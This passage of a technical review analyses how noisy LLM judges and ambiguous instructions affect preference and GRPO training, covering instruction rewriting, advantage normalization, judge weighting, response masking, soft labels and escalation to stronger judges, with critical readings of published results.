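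The team applied this to 32,000 instructions from UltraFeedback. With Llama-3-8B and DPO, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 11.90 with the original instructions to 18.78 with the refined ones. Mistral 7B improved less, from 12.95 to 14.60. The team did not rewrite the test instructions, so the models had improved on requests as people normally write them.

Lee and colleagues compared their method with several alternatives, using Llama-3-8B and DPO.

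| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 11.90 |
| RIP | 8.63 |
| Simple filter on reward | 9.00 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 9.75 |
| Improved responses to the original instructions | 11.81 |
| Refined instructions | 18.78 |

RIP did worse than no filter here, whereas it gained more than nine points in Yu and colleagues' experiments. One reason may be that UltraFeedback contains less junk than WildChat, so a filter removes more good instructions. The smaller gains from filtering model-written instructions in *CoT-Self-Instruct* fit this explanation. The starting models also differ. Yu and colleagues used Llama models that had been through full post-training, while Lee and colleagues started from one that had only learned from example responses and may have needed more data. Neither difference clearly accounts for so large a reversal, and the simple reward filter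 also did worse than no filter.

The gain from rewriting also depends partly on the reward model. When ArmoRM selected the instructions but a different reward model labelled the pairs, the score rose from 11.71 to 13.86, about a third of the original gain. In online training, where the model keeps writing new responses as it learns, a rewriting step added 0.29 to 0.69 points.

It isn't clear that the reward threshold is needed. In one test, GPT-4o rewrote every instruction once, regardless of reward, and the score was 19.54, slightly above the 18.78 from up to three rounds of selective rewriting. This shows that the gain doesn't come merely from drawing new responses until both pass, but it doesn't support the idea that a low reward identifies the instructions most in need of repair. A threshold would still save money, since each rewrite costs about $0.0026.

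People who compared the original and refined instructions judged that 88.4% of the rewrites kept the core of the task. The other 11.6% may be better training examples, but for a different task. Changing the task can also make an edit appear to resolve a disagreement between judges.

### Ambiguity, difficulty and usefulness

The direct evidence about ambiguity in these results comes only from inspections of the instructions that a filter removes and from experiments that change the wording. The training gains in *AIR*, *CoT-Self-Instruct* and the preference-variance study show which data was useful, but its usefulness could depend on the difficulty of the tasks or the quality of the responses rather than on ambiguity.

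To examine what RIP removes, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B grade WildChat instructions on whether they contained a clear, specific and concise question. They counted an instruction as low quality if both models gave it one of the two lowest of five grades.

| Filter | Low-quality instructions remaining |
|---|---|
| None | 22.9% |
| Gap | 17.7% |
| Length of the rejected response | 13.9% |
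| Reward of the rejected response | 10.4% |
| All three | 8.9% |

The gap filter was the weakest of the three at removing low-quality instructions. If it kept half of the instructions, as in the main experiment, about 28% of those it discarded were low quality. Response variance therefore gives some information about instruction quality, but a filter based on it discards mostly acceptable instructions. Low quality also covers much more than ambiguity.

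Some of the removed instructions are plainly underspecified. Some users had pasted in code with no request, or with only "improve this code." Llama replied to bare code by rewriting, completing, reviewing or explaining it, and the rewards varied accordingly, as the second RIP hypothesis predicts. The filters on the rejected response also caught 804 fragments of film-style dialogue and 279 story excerpts, mostly with no indication of what the model should do with them.

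Other removed instructions were clear. One group of 646 asked for a very short reply to a message, and most of them failed because such replies are short and tend to earn low rewards. Another 466 mostly asked for comic stories about fictional characters, which Llama tended to refuse. The gap filter also rejected requests for imaginative writing, which allow many good answers. One asked for four fictional versions of Silicon Valley in 1940. Yu and colleagues accept that instructions with large gaps aren't necessarily low quality.

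Unsafe requests show most clearly that an instruction can have high variance without being ambiguous. They made up 12.27% of the original WildChat sample, and RIP kept none of them. Guo and colleagues use "How to hack a computer?" as their example of a valuable instruction with high preference variance, because a model may either comply or refuse. The request is easy to understand, and the variance comes from the model's inconsistent behaviour. A developer who wants the model to refuse reliably would have good reason to keep the request.

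The rewriting experiment is closer to a test of cause because it changes the instructions themselves. Paraphrasing lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score, so new wording alone doesn't explain the gain. But GPT-4o could also make an instruction safer, shorter or easier to answer, and any of these might help. When it rewrote every instruction without feedback on the seven criteria, the score still rose to 16.23, and that increase was more than half of the increase with feedback.

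Lee and colleagues also checked whether the instructions that became clearer were the ones whose responses improved. With feedback, the gain in the lower reward had a correlation of 0.077 with the gain in clarity, 0.015 with the gain in specificity and −0.005 with the gain in completeness. Yet an underspecified instruction should benefit most from becoming more specific and complete. Either GPT-4o's ratings are a poor measure of these qualities, or rewriting helps mostly for other reasons. A more direct test would be to have people mark the ambiguous instructions, then to clarify some of those and only paraphrase the rest before training.

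## How gating and down-weighting change a training update

The filters and rewrites described so far mostly act on instructions before training starts. In GRPO, a developer can also respond to uncertainty during training by changing the influence of a single judge, response or instruction. The effect depends on how GRPO turns rewards into an update.

### From rewards to advantages

After subtracting the group's average from each reward, GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation:

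advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The advantage sets how strongly the update encourages or discourages a response. In the first of the two invented groups below, the four responses are equally good, and their scores differ only because of the judge's errors. In the second, the scores differ because the responses differ in quality.

| Cause of the differences | Rewards | Standard deviation | Advantages | Without the division |
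|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge noise | 0.55, 0.65, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.035 | −1.41, 1.41, 0, 0 | −0.05, 0.05, 0, 0 |
| Real quality | 0.20, 1.00, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.283 | −1.41, 1.41, 0, 0 | −0.40, 0.40, 0, 0 |

After the division, noise of 0.05 points pushes the model as hard as a real difference eight times as large. Without the division, the noise still pushes the model in an arbitrary direction, but only an eighth as hard as the real difference does.

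*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO, a version without the division. Another variant, DAPO, leaves out groups whose rewards are all the same. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, Dr. GRPO ignores it, and DAPO uses it to select groups. DAPO's rule would not remove the noisy group above, because that group's rewards differ slightly.

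*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested the division on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with a reward model scoring open-ended responses. Removing the division raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 48.7 to 52.6 and the creative-writing score on Arena-Hard from 61.1 to 68.1. Removing it made little difference in mathematics, where an exact check gave rewards of 0 or 1. These results fit the noise explanation, but removing the division also changes the overall size of the updates, which could account for some of the gain.

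*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a more extreme failure. When an AI agent fails every attempt at a task, its main rewards are all equal, so a tiny bonus for predicting what will happen next accounts for nearly all the variance. The division enlarges this bonus so much that it dominates the update, and training collapses.

The division also has advantages. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, 2026) proves that under mild conditions it speeds up learning by adapting the update size to each instruction. In Ge's experiments, the division helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model, mainly in the middle of training, when some instructions had much more response variance than others. It made no detectable difference to a 7-billion-parameter model.

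### Averaging several judgments

If n judgments of a response have independent errors, each with variance v, their average has an error variance of v/n. Zheng and colleagues show what this does to the direction of an update. They define the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) as the variance in true quality within a group divided by the variance of the judge's errors. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, a response one standard deviation from the group's true average gets an advantage with the correct sign with probability

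Φ(√(SNR / (1 − 1/G)))

where G is the number of responses and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With eight responses and an SNR of 1, the sign is correct 86% of the time. Averaging four judgments raises the SNR to 4 and the probability to 98%. Sampling more responses doesn't have this effect. With an SNR of 1, the probability falls slightly as the group grows, towards 84%.

However, averaging several judgments per response doesn't shrink the update from the noisy group in the table. Averaging four would typically halve the differences between rewards, giving values such as 0.575, 0.625, 0.60 and 0.60, but dividing by the standard deviation would turn these back into advantages of −1.41, 1.41, 0 and 0. Averaging helps reveal real differences between responses, but when there are none, GRPO still makes a full-size update.

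Averaging also doesn't remove errors that the judges share. The nine-judge panel described earlier was equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. If the same held for rewards, averaging all nine would cut the error variance to 46% of a single judge's. Adding more judges with the same correlation between errors could not bring it below 39%. Averaging repeated runs of one judge would help even less, because every run has the same biases.

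With an ambiguous instruction, the average can favour a response that suits nobody. Suppose the judges divide equally between the two readings of "Make this report shorter for the board", and the model writes these three versions:

| Version | Score as a brief | Score as a shorter report | Average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directors' brief | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.71 |
| Same report, fewer words | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.71 |
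| Compromise | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.41 |

The model learns to write the compromise. If users need a response that scores at least 0.8 on their own reading of the instruction, the compromise fails all of them, while each of the other responses would have satisfied some of them. Averaging therefore makes sense only if a fairly good response for everyone is better than an excellent one for half of them. That is sometimes true, but we can't tell from the judges' scores.

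Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, study legitimate disagreement on Reddit, where several people answer the same request for film recommendations with different titles. An existing method, Rank-GRPO, picks one reply for each training example and rewards the model for listing the titles in it. On the main dataset, the choice of reply accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages, so the model was mostly learning the taste of the person whose reply was picked.

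Li and colleagues prove that averaging the rewards over all the replies leaves the expected update unchanged and never increases its variance. But the proof requires a divisor that doesn't depend on the group's own rewards, and GRPO's divisor does. If one of eight lists includes a film that only one of 40 people named, that list's average reward is 1/40 and the other lists' rewards are 0. Dividing gives that list an advantage of about 2.6, roughly what it would get if all 40 people had named the film.

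They therefore give full credit for any title that at least one person named. In all ten combinations of model and dataset, this took only 25% to 53% as many steps to match the old method's accuracy at 2,000 steps. In a test on a small model, averaging did about as well as full credit, so most of the benefit seems to come from using all the replies.

The equivalent rule for the board report would reward each version with its highest score under any reading. The rewards would be 1.0, 1.0 and 0.7, and the compromise would receive the lowest. However, a single careless judge could give a bad response full credit. Unlike a list of films, which can please several people at once, a report usually has to follow one reading.

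### Giving consistent judges more weight

A plain average treats a reliable judge and an erratic one alike. If judge k has error variance vₖ and weight wₖ, and the errors are independent, the weighted average has a variance of Σ wₖ²vₖ. Shifting a little weight between two judges stops helping when wₖvₖ is the same for both, so the best weights are proportional to 1/vₖ:

weight of judge k = (1/vₖ) / Σ (1/vⱼ)

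For example, suppose one judge scores a response 0.8 with a variance of 0.01, and another scores it 0.4 with a variance of 0.04. Weighting each score by the inverse of its variance gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and a reward of 0.72. The reward's variance is 0.008, compared with 0.0125 for a plain average.

This result holds only if the judges are right on average and their variances reflect their actual errors. *AdaRubric* (2026), which weights scores by the judge's stated confidence, likewise claims the lowest possible variance only if noise falls in a particular way as confidence rises. If the response above deserves 0.4, the weighted reward is off by 0.32, while the plain average is off by 0.2. The weighted error is larger because the confident judge is wrong and its confidence gives it more influence. Lail's judge was most confident about the dice it had no information on.

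Ambiguous instructions make this worse because a judge that uses only one reading will score consistently and receive a large weight, while a judge that uses both may give more varied scores and receive a smaller weight.

RaRE, the method of Liu and colleagues, calculates these weights separately for each response, which can turn a harmless bias into a harmful one. Suppose two responses are equally good, and a strict judge gives both 0.5 while a lenient judge gives both 0.7. A plain average gives each response 0.6, so the bias cancels. But if the strict judge has a weight of 0.8 on one response and 0.2 on the other, the rewards are 0.54 and 0.66. The model then learns to prefer the response on which the lenient judge was more confident. Using the same weights for the whole group would avoid this.

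### Masking responses and dropping instructions

A developer can also mask a response, which means removing it from the update, when judges disagree about it too much. The effect depends on when the masking happens. In the next example, two judges gave the fourth response 0.1 and 0.7, for an average of 0.4.

| Response | Reward | No mask | Mask after calculating advantages | Mask before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
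| 1 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.24 | −1.41 |
| 4 (disputed) | 0.4 | −1.70 | 0 | 0 |

If the mask comes after the calculation, the disputed score still lowers the average, so all three remaining responses become more likely. If the mask comes before the calculation, the third response changes from slightly encouraged to strongly discouraged, because the division enlarges the small gap between 0.8 and 0.9.

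On a limited scale, judges can disagree widely only about responses with average scores near the middle. Disputed responses therefore differ from the rest, contrary to the assumption behind masking. With two judges and scores from 0 to 1, a response that averages 0.9 can have a gap of at most 0.2, while one that averages 0.5 can have a gap of 1. A mask that removes responses with gaps above 0.5 can only remove those with averages between 0.25 and 0.75. It may also remove some kinds of response more often than others. If the model answers the board request by asking how long the report should be, some judges will probably reward the question and others will mark it as a failure to do the task, so the mask would remove responses from which the model could learn to ask.

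When the judges' disagreement on an instruction exceeds a threshold, the gate can drop the whole instruction by setting all its advantages to zero. This avoids distorting the comparison within a group, but it changes the mix of instructions. If a batch has four ambiguous instructions and six clear ones, and the gate removes three ambiguous ones and one clear one, the ambiguous share falls from 40% to 17%. If the developer refills the batch with instructions that pass the gate, the kinds of instruction that remain also gain influence. A developer who gates this way assumes that the model can learn what it needs from the remaining instructions.

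Another fault of a fixed threshold is that a gate based only on disagreement between judges would treat the two groups at the start of the section alike. Judge errors of 0.05 cause the whole update in the noisy group but would hardly affect the group with real differences.

### Shrinking the weight of an instruction

Comparing the noise with the response variance solves this problem. Suppose the true gaps between the rewards and their group average have variance S, and independent judge noise adds variance N. A weight w that multiplies the noisy gaps produces an average squared error of

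(1 − w)² × S + w² × N

which is smallest when

w = S / (S + N)

So the best weight is the share of the observed variance that is real. In the noisy group, S is 0 and the weight is 0. In the other group, S is 0.08, and adding the same noise (N = 0.00125) lowers the weight only to 0.98. If GRPO has already divided by the standard deviation, the best weight is the square root of this share.

The developer must apply the weight after dividing by the group's standard deviation, because halving every reward in a group also halves the standard deviation and leaves the advantages unchanged. Estimating the weight is harder, since a few reruns give a very poor estimate of N for a single response. Pooling the estimates over the whole group would help.

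Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting*, derive a version for rewards of 0 and 1. They assume that each reward is wrong with the same probability p, independently of the others, and that p is below one half. If r is the observed share of successes, the estimated true share is

t = (r − p) / (1 − 2p)

limited to between 0 and 1, and the weight on the group's advantages is

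w = (1 − 2p) × √(t(1 − t)) / √(r(1 − r))

Shen and colleagues choose one value of p for a whole run. A developer with several judges could instead estimate p for each instruction, because two judges that make independent errors at rate p disagree on a fraction 2p(1 − p) of the responses. Disagreement on 18% of responses implies p = 0.1, and 32% implies p = 0.2. The table gives the resulting weights for a group of eight.

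| Responses marked correct | No disagreement | 18% disagreement | 32% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 2 of 8 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| 1 of 8 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0 |

The formula therefore both down-weights and gates. It penalizes a group with one success most heavily because a single mistaken verdict could have produced that success and given the response an advantage of 2.65. But one success in eight may also mean the model has just begun to solve a hard problem, in which case the formula would discard a valuable example.

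In Shen and colleagues' mathematics tests, their method averaged 56.0% with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 51.5% for ordinary GRPO. When they added 20% noise to the rewards, ordinary GRPO showed no meaningful learning in the first 100 steps, while their method kept improving. Mathematics fits the method's assumptions fairly well, but competent judges may disagree about an ambiguous instruction without error, and the formula would treat their different readings as noise.

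### Soft labels for preference pairs

DPO has no group average, so the remedy takes another form. If three of five judges prefer response A to response B, a forced choice labels A as the winner, exactly as if all five had preferred it. A soft label keeps the share, q = 0.6, and uses it in the loss:

loss = −q log P − (1 − q) log(1 − P)

P is the model's implied probability that A is better, and it starts at 0.5. The update to the log-odds of P is q − P, where q is the target probability. A forced choice sets q to 1, so the update is 1 − P. Down-weighting multiplies that update by a constant, 0.2 in this example.

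| Current P | Forced choice | Forced choice with weight 0.2 | Soft label of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.04 | −0.20 |

The soft label and the down-weighted choice give the same update at first. Training on the soft label raises P only until it reaches 0.6, and lowers it if it goes higher, while training on the down-weighted choice keeps raising P towards 1, though more slowly than at full weight.

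Li and colleagues cite studies in which soft labels from several annotators improved supervised training and made it more stable. A target of 0.6 is right if 60% of users would prefer A, but if A is correct and two of the five judges made mistakes, that target trains the model to be unsure about a question with a clear answer. A panel of five also gives a crude estimate, since one changed vote moves q by 0.2.

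### GRPO when the rewards are sometimes wrong

The remedies would matter less if GRPO could average out the noise by itself over a long run. Two theoretical papers reach different conclusions about this. Both assume that every response is either right or wrong and that the judge's error rates depend only on which of the two it is. The key quantity in both is

J = share of right responses passed − share of wrong responses passed

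A judge that passes 80% of right responses and 10% of wrong ones has a J of 0.7. Random verdicts give 0.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Rate or Fate?* that noise slows learning but does not change the final result as long as J is positive. They treat the model as choosing among a few recurring ways of solving a problem, and they assume many responses and small updates. If J is positive, the share of wrong responses eventually falls to zero. If J is 0, the model drifts without improving, and if J is negative, wrong responses eventually replace correct ones. When they trained a model to write Python with artificial noise in the rewards, its accuracy improved or worsened according to the sign of J.

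El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove instead that noise lowers the final accuracy. They assume a positive J and a penalty of fixed strength that keeps the model close to its starting point. Without the division, noise multiplies the average update by J. With it, the factor is

J × (standard deviation of the true rewards) / (standard deviation of the noisy rewards)

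For the judge above, this is 0.70 when half the responses are right and 0.56 when a tenth are right. The penalty stays at full strength while the reward's effect weakens, so the two balance at a lower accuracy.

The penalty probably explains why the papers disagree, since the basic equation of Rad and colleagues leaves it out. If a model starts at 50% accuracy and the penalty has a strength of 1, the formula of El Mansouri and colleagues gives a final accuracy of about 82% with this judge and practically 100% with a perfect one. With a strength of 0.1, both are practically 100%. When the penalty is weak, a real run is therefore more likely to learn slowly than to level off at a lower accuracy.

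El Mansouri and colleagues also propose a correction. If the judge passes wrong responses at rate f and rejects right ones at rate m, the corrected reward is

(observed reward − f) / (1 − f − m)

With rates of 0.1 and 0.2, a reward of 1 becomes 1.29 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.14. Right responses then average 1 and wrong ones 0. The correction has no effect in ordinary GRPO, because subtracting a constant from every reward and rescaling leaves the advantages unchanged. The method therefore either omits GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation or divides by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation.

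With these error rates and no division, a small Qwen model scored 69.4% on school mathematics without the correction and 71.2% with it, compared with 74.3% with perfect rewards. In another test, which kept the ordinary division, the correction should have changed nothing, but the score fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with another. Differences of a few points, including the first gain, may therefore be due to chance or details of the setup.

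*SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) analyses a variant that converts rewards into weights using an exponential function with a temperature. If the reward noise is small and averages zero, its expected effect on the update grows with the square of the ratio of noise to temperature, so halving the noise cuts the effect to about a quarter. This guarantee is of little use once the noise is about as large as the temperature.

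These results don't cover a judge that favours long responses, because its errors depend on more than whether a response is right. They also don't cover an ambiguous instruction, which has no single set of right responses. Suppose an instruction has two readings that always lead to opposite verdicts, and the judge applies one of them perfectly. J is 1 for users who meant that reading and −1 for users who meant the other. The rewards contain no noise, yet training makes the model steadily worse for the second group. Averaging more runs or weighting by consistency would not prevent this.

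## Training runs that gate or down-weight by judge disagreement

In GRPO training runs, Liu and colleagues weighted two judges by their confidence and masked the responses on which the judges disagreed most. The combined method, RaRE, beat every judge they tested when used alone, but the gain is about as large as the differences between training runs that should have given nearly the same result.

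### How RaRE works

The team trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model with no post-training, on medical or scientific questions with rubrics. At each of 100 steps, the model wrote eight responses to each of eight questions. In the full method, two judges rate every response from 1 to 5 against the whole rubric, and RaRE reads the probability that each judge assigns to each rating. From these probabilities it calculates the judge's mean rating and the variance, then

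weight of a judge = 1 / (1 + variance)

reward = weighted average of the mean ratings / 5

Suppose one judge puts all its probability on a score of 2 and the other splits its probability equally between 3 and 5. The second judge has a mean of 4, a variance of 1 and a weight of one half, so the weighted average is 2.67 and the reward is 0.53, compared with 0.60 under a plain average.

Adding 1 to the variance keeps the weights much closer together than weighting by the inverse variance alone, so an overconfident judge can do less damage. On a scale from 1 to 5 the variance can't exceed 4, so one judge never counts more than five times as much as the other. The two judges in the earlier example, which had weights of 0.8 and 0.2, would have 0.59 and 0.41 under RaRE.

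RaRE masks a response when the gap between the two ratings exceeds a set share of the scale, which in medicine is 0.30, or 1.2 points. It then replaces the masked response's reward with the average reward of the unmasked responses in the group, which makes its advantage zero. Because this replacement comes before the division by the group's standard deviation, the squared advantages in a group always have the same total under the paper's formula. Masking two responses out of eight therefore concentrates the update on the other six without making it smaller.

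### The results on medical questions

The table gives scores on the 3,931 English prompts of HealthBench, where the untrained model scored 0.257.

| Judges that set the reward | How RaRE combined them | No mask | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Single judge | 0.339 | 0.342 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Single judge | 0.338 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 | Plain average | 0.307 | 0.347 |
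| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini | Plain average | – | 0.295 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini | Weighted average | 0.330 | 0.364 |

Averaging two judges did not beat the best single judge, with or without the weights. Masking added 0.040 for one pair and 0.034 for the other, and Liu and colleagues call it the most important part of the method.

Two other results in the table make this less certain. The first row is the cleanest test of masking, because GPT-4o-mini set the reward in both runs and DeepSeek only helped decide which responses to mask. The gain was 0.003. In the other result, masking disputed responses but taking a plain average of the two judges' scores produced a worse model than using either judge alone.

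The rise from 0.295 to 0.364 is also hard to attribute to the confidence weights, because the two averages use different ratings. The plain average uses whole-number ratings, while the weighted one uses each judge's mean rating, so a judge that assigns 55% probability to a 5 and 45% to a 4 contributes 4.55 instead of 5. The finer scores separate responses that would otherwise tie, which could help GRPO even if both judges had equal weight.

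This comparison has the same evaluation problem as the single-judge one, because GPT-4o-mini both trained the best model and graded the test. To check the results, Liu and colleagues had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another company, regrade the saved responses. The full method still scored highest, at 0.355 against 0.332 for DeepSeek alone, but the masked Gemini–DeepSeek pair fell to 0.322 and no longer beat DeepSeek.

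### How much of the gain could be chance

Liu and colleagues report no repeated training runs for HealthBench. Their 95% intervals don't overlap (0.353 to 0.374 for the full method and 0.329 to 0.349 for the best single judge), but these intervals measure how much the score would vary with a different sample of test prompts. A second training run with the same settings could change the score by more than that. Repeating the runs would have been fairly cheap, since each takes about an hour on eight GPUs and costs $4.46 in judge fees.

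The search for the best masking threshold gives some idea of how much runs vary. The team trained models with the Gemini–DeepSeek judge pair at four thresholds and tested each model on 1,000 HealthBench prompts. The judges gave whole-number ratings, apparently from 1 to 10, so the last column shows the rating gap each threshold would require.

| Threshold | Responses masked | Score | Smallest gap masked |
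|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0% | 0.314 | – |
| 0.35 | 2% | 0.273 | 4 points |
| 0.30 | 5% | 0.330 | 3 points |
| 0.25 | 9% | 0.301 | 3 points |
| 0.15 | 14% | 0.251 | 2 points |

Masking 2% of responses lowered the score by 0.041, while masking 5% raised it by 0.016. If masking helped by removing unreliable rewards, we would expect the score to rise and then fall as the mask became stricter. The paper explains the low score at 2% as too little filtering, but filtering too little could only bring the score back towards the unmasked 0.314, not push it well below.

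If the judges gave whole-number ratings on a ten-point scale, thresholds of 0.25 and 0.30 mask exactly the same gaps, because a gap of two points is 0.22 of the scale's length and a gap of three is 0.33. The same is true on a scale from 1 to 5. Yet the two runs scored 0.301 and 0.330. With whole-number ratings, that difference of 0.029 would be due only to variation between runs, and it is larger than the full method's lead of 0.025 over the best single judge.

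Response length may explain part of the unevenness. In this smaller test the team cut responses off at 1,024 tokens, and training under many of the judges made responses much longer. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as judge reached the cap on 97% of prompts and scored 0.208, compared with 0.322 on the full test, where the limit was 8,192 tokens. A run that produced longer responses would score lower regardless of its mask's effect.

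The search was just as uneven for DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini. Without a mask, the weighted average scored 0.331 on half of HealthBench. Thresholds of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.25 gave 0.337, 0.365 and 0.235, so lowering the threshold from 0.30 to 0.25, which reduced the required gap from 1.2 points to 1.0, left the model worse than before training. Liu and colleagues chose 0.30 on this half and confirmed it on the other half, where it scored 0.362. The second score rules out luck with the test prompts but not a lucky training run, because both scores come from the same trained model.

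Changing the weights slightly had a similarly large effect. When the team used each judge's highest probability as its weight, the score on the 1,000 prompts fell from 0.336 to 0.214. The two rules often produce nearly the same reward. For example, if one judge is 90% sure of a 4 and 10% sure of a 5, and the other is 60% sure of a 3 and 40% sure of a 4, the first rule gives an average rating of 3.77 and the second gives 3.82. The rules may differ more on the responses that matter, but unstable training seems a more likely explanation for the drop.

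On scientific questions, the team trained five models per setting. The full method scored 0.412 on half of GPQA Diamond, and the best single judge scored 0.406. The difference is less than one of the 99 questions in that half, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't significant. The evidence for the mask is a little better here. Adding it to the weighted average raised the score from 0.372 to 0.412, and on the half used to choose the threshold, all four masks scored higher than no mask. But two thresholds that masked almost the same share of responses, 24% and 25%, scored 0.380 and 0.356.

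A control that masks the same number of responses at random would show whether RaRE's gain depends on using disagreement to choose them. Removing part of the training signal at random could itself help. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes scoring each group of responses on a random subset of the rubric's criteria, redrawn at every step, so that the model can't rely on a few generic criteria. The comparison is loose because RaRE masks responses, not criteria, but without the control we can't rule out that random masking would produce some of the same gain.

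### Why the judges disagreed

RaRE masks the individual responses that the judges disagree about, and drops an instruction from training only if they disagree about every response to it. Liu and colleagues inspected some masked cases from four later runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model, but nobody labelled the masked cases as ambiguous or clear.

In one question, a mother needs bone marrow and her child refuses to donate it. The rubric required a clear statement that nobody should overrule the child. The response argued that overriding the refusal could be justified, and GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 while DeepSeek rated it 1.96. In another case, the rubric required a response to identify the hormone motilin and mention the migrating motor complex, a pattern of contractions in the gut. The response identified motilin but didn't mention the complex, and the ratings were 4.00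 and 2.63.

Both rubrics are explicit, so Liu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how strictly each judge applies them. Two chosen examples can't establish this for the rest, but the direction of the disagreement is strong evidence. The mask removed 25.35% of the 25,600 responses, and GPT-4o-mini rated 99.61% of those higher than DeepSeek did. If the judges had interpreted ambiguous questions differently, each should have given the higher rating fairly often.

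Ambiguity could still contribute. A lenient judge might accept any reasonable reading of a question while a strict judge accepts only one, so the lenient judge would always give the higher score. To test this, people could label a sample of masked and unmasked questions as ambiguous or clear without seeing the ratings. If ambiguous questions were no more common among the masked ones, strictness alone would explain the pattern.

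The higher rate of masking in science also seems to come from the judges. The chosen threshold masked about 24% of responses in science, compared with 5% in medicine, and Liu and colleagues infer that judges inherently disagree more about what makes a good scientific response. However, the judges were DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini for the science figure and Gemini and DeepSeek for the medicine figure, so the different judges could account for the whole gap.

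GPT-4o-mini is a lenient judge of science answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared judges' verdicts on single criteria with the majority verdict of three stronger models. GPT-4o-mini gave undeserved credit in 19.8% of its verdicts on science and 10.3% on medicine. The figures for GPT-OSS-120B were 5.5% and 4.8%. If the science questions were much more ambiguous than the medical ones, GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge, should also have shown a large gap between the two subjects.

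So the mask probably works mostly by filtering out undeserved credit from one judge. That could be a good reason to use it, but rewriting the masked questions to make them clearer wouldn't fix that judge's grading.

### Sending disputed cases to a stronger judge

When one judge is simply mistaken, a better judge could settle the matter, and the response wouldn't have to be thrown away. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, built a system that does this. A fast reward model compares two responses and estimates the difference in quality between them. If it is too uncertain, the slower model DeepSeek-R1 decides which response is better or declares a tie. The training method resembles GRPO and needs only these differences:

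advantage of a response = average of its estimated differences from the other responses in the group

A tie counts as a difference of zero, so it adds nothing to the update.

The reward model may be uncertain because people's preferences are divided, or because a pair is unlike any of the 6,766 human comparisons it was trained on. Xu and colleagues send a pair to a stronger judge only for the second kind of uncertainty, which they estimate from the pair's distance from the training data, because a stronger judge can't remove real disagreement among people. The reward model would therefore still handle an ambiguous request that resembles the training data.

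Choosing pairs this way made the judging more accurate. On RM-Bench, a test of whether a judge can tell good responses from bad ones, the reward model alone was right 68.0% of the time. Sending the most uncertain 44% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised this to 81.9%, compared with 77.1% for a random 44%. The gain was about 24 points each in mathematics and code but only 6 points in chat. Escalation seems to work best on tasks with a right answer, where unclear instructions are probably less common.

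Xu and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 20,000 prompts, with four responses to each. The table compares escalating uncertain pairs with escalating a similar number of random pairs.

| Share of pairs escalated | Arena-Hard, uncertain pairs | Arena-Hard, random pairs | AlpacaEval 2, uncertain pairs | AlpacaEval 2, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1 | 28.1 | 25.4 | 25.4 |
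| About 6.5% | 28.9 | 26.5 | 26.3 | 25.7 |
| About 9% | 28.9 | 27.7 | 26.3 | 25.1 |
| About 18% | 29.8 | 28.5 | 26.5 | 26.0 |

Unlike RaRE, this design includes a random control, and escalating uncertain pairs beat escalating random ones in all six comparisons. The margins are only 0.5 to 2.4 points, though, with one score per setting. Sending a random 6.5% of pairs to a much better judge appears to have lowered the Arena-Hard score by 1.6 points, which is hard to explain except as chance. On a third test, MT-Bench, random escalation of 6.5% tied for the best result.

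The team also didn't try a run that dropped the uncertain pairs. The experiment supports using uncertainty to decide which pairs to send to a strong judge, but it can't show whether escalating them is better than masking them.

### Does better judging give better training?

Escalation assumes that more accurate verdicts produce a better model. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption by changing how a judge reports its verdicts. They trained two small Qwen models with GRPO, using either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the more capable GPT-OSS-20B as judge. They measured the judges' accuracy against the majority verdict of three stronger models, and used GPT-OSS-120B to grade the trained models on four medical and scientific tests.

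| Change to the judging | Effect on the judge's accuracy | Effect on the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Rate each criterion from 0 to 10, not yes or no | Mixed, and lower in all four settings with GPT-OSS-20B | Better in 10 of 16 comparisons, including 7 of 8 with GPT-OSS-20B |
| Give the verdict before the explanation | Most accurate of three formats in 5 of 8 settings | Best of three formats in 12 of 16 |
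| Judge all criteria in one call | Lower in 7 of 8 settings | Better in only 6 of 16 |

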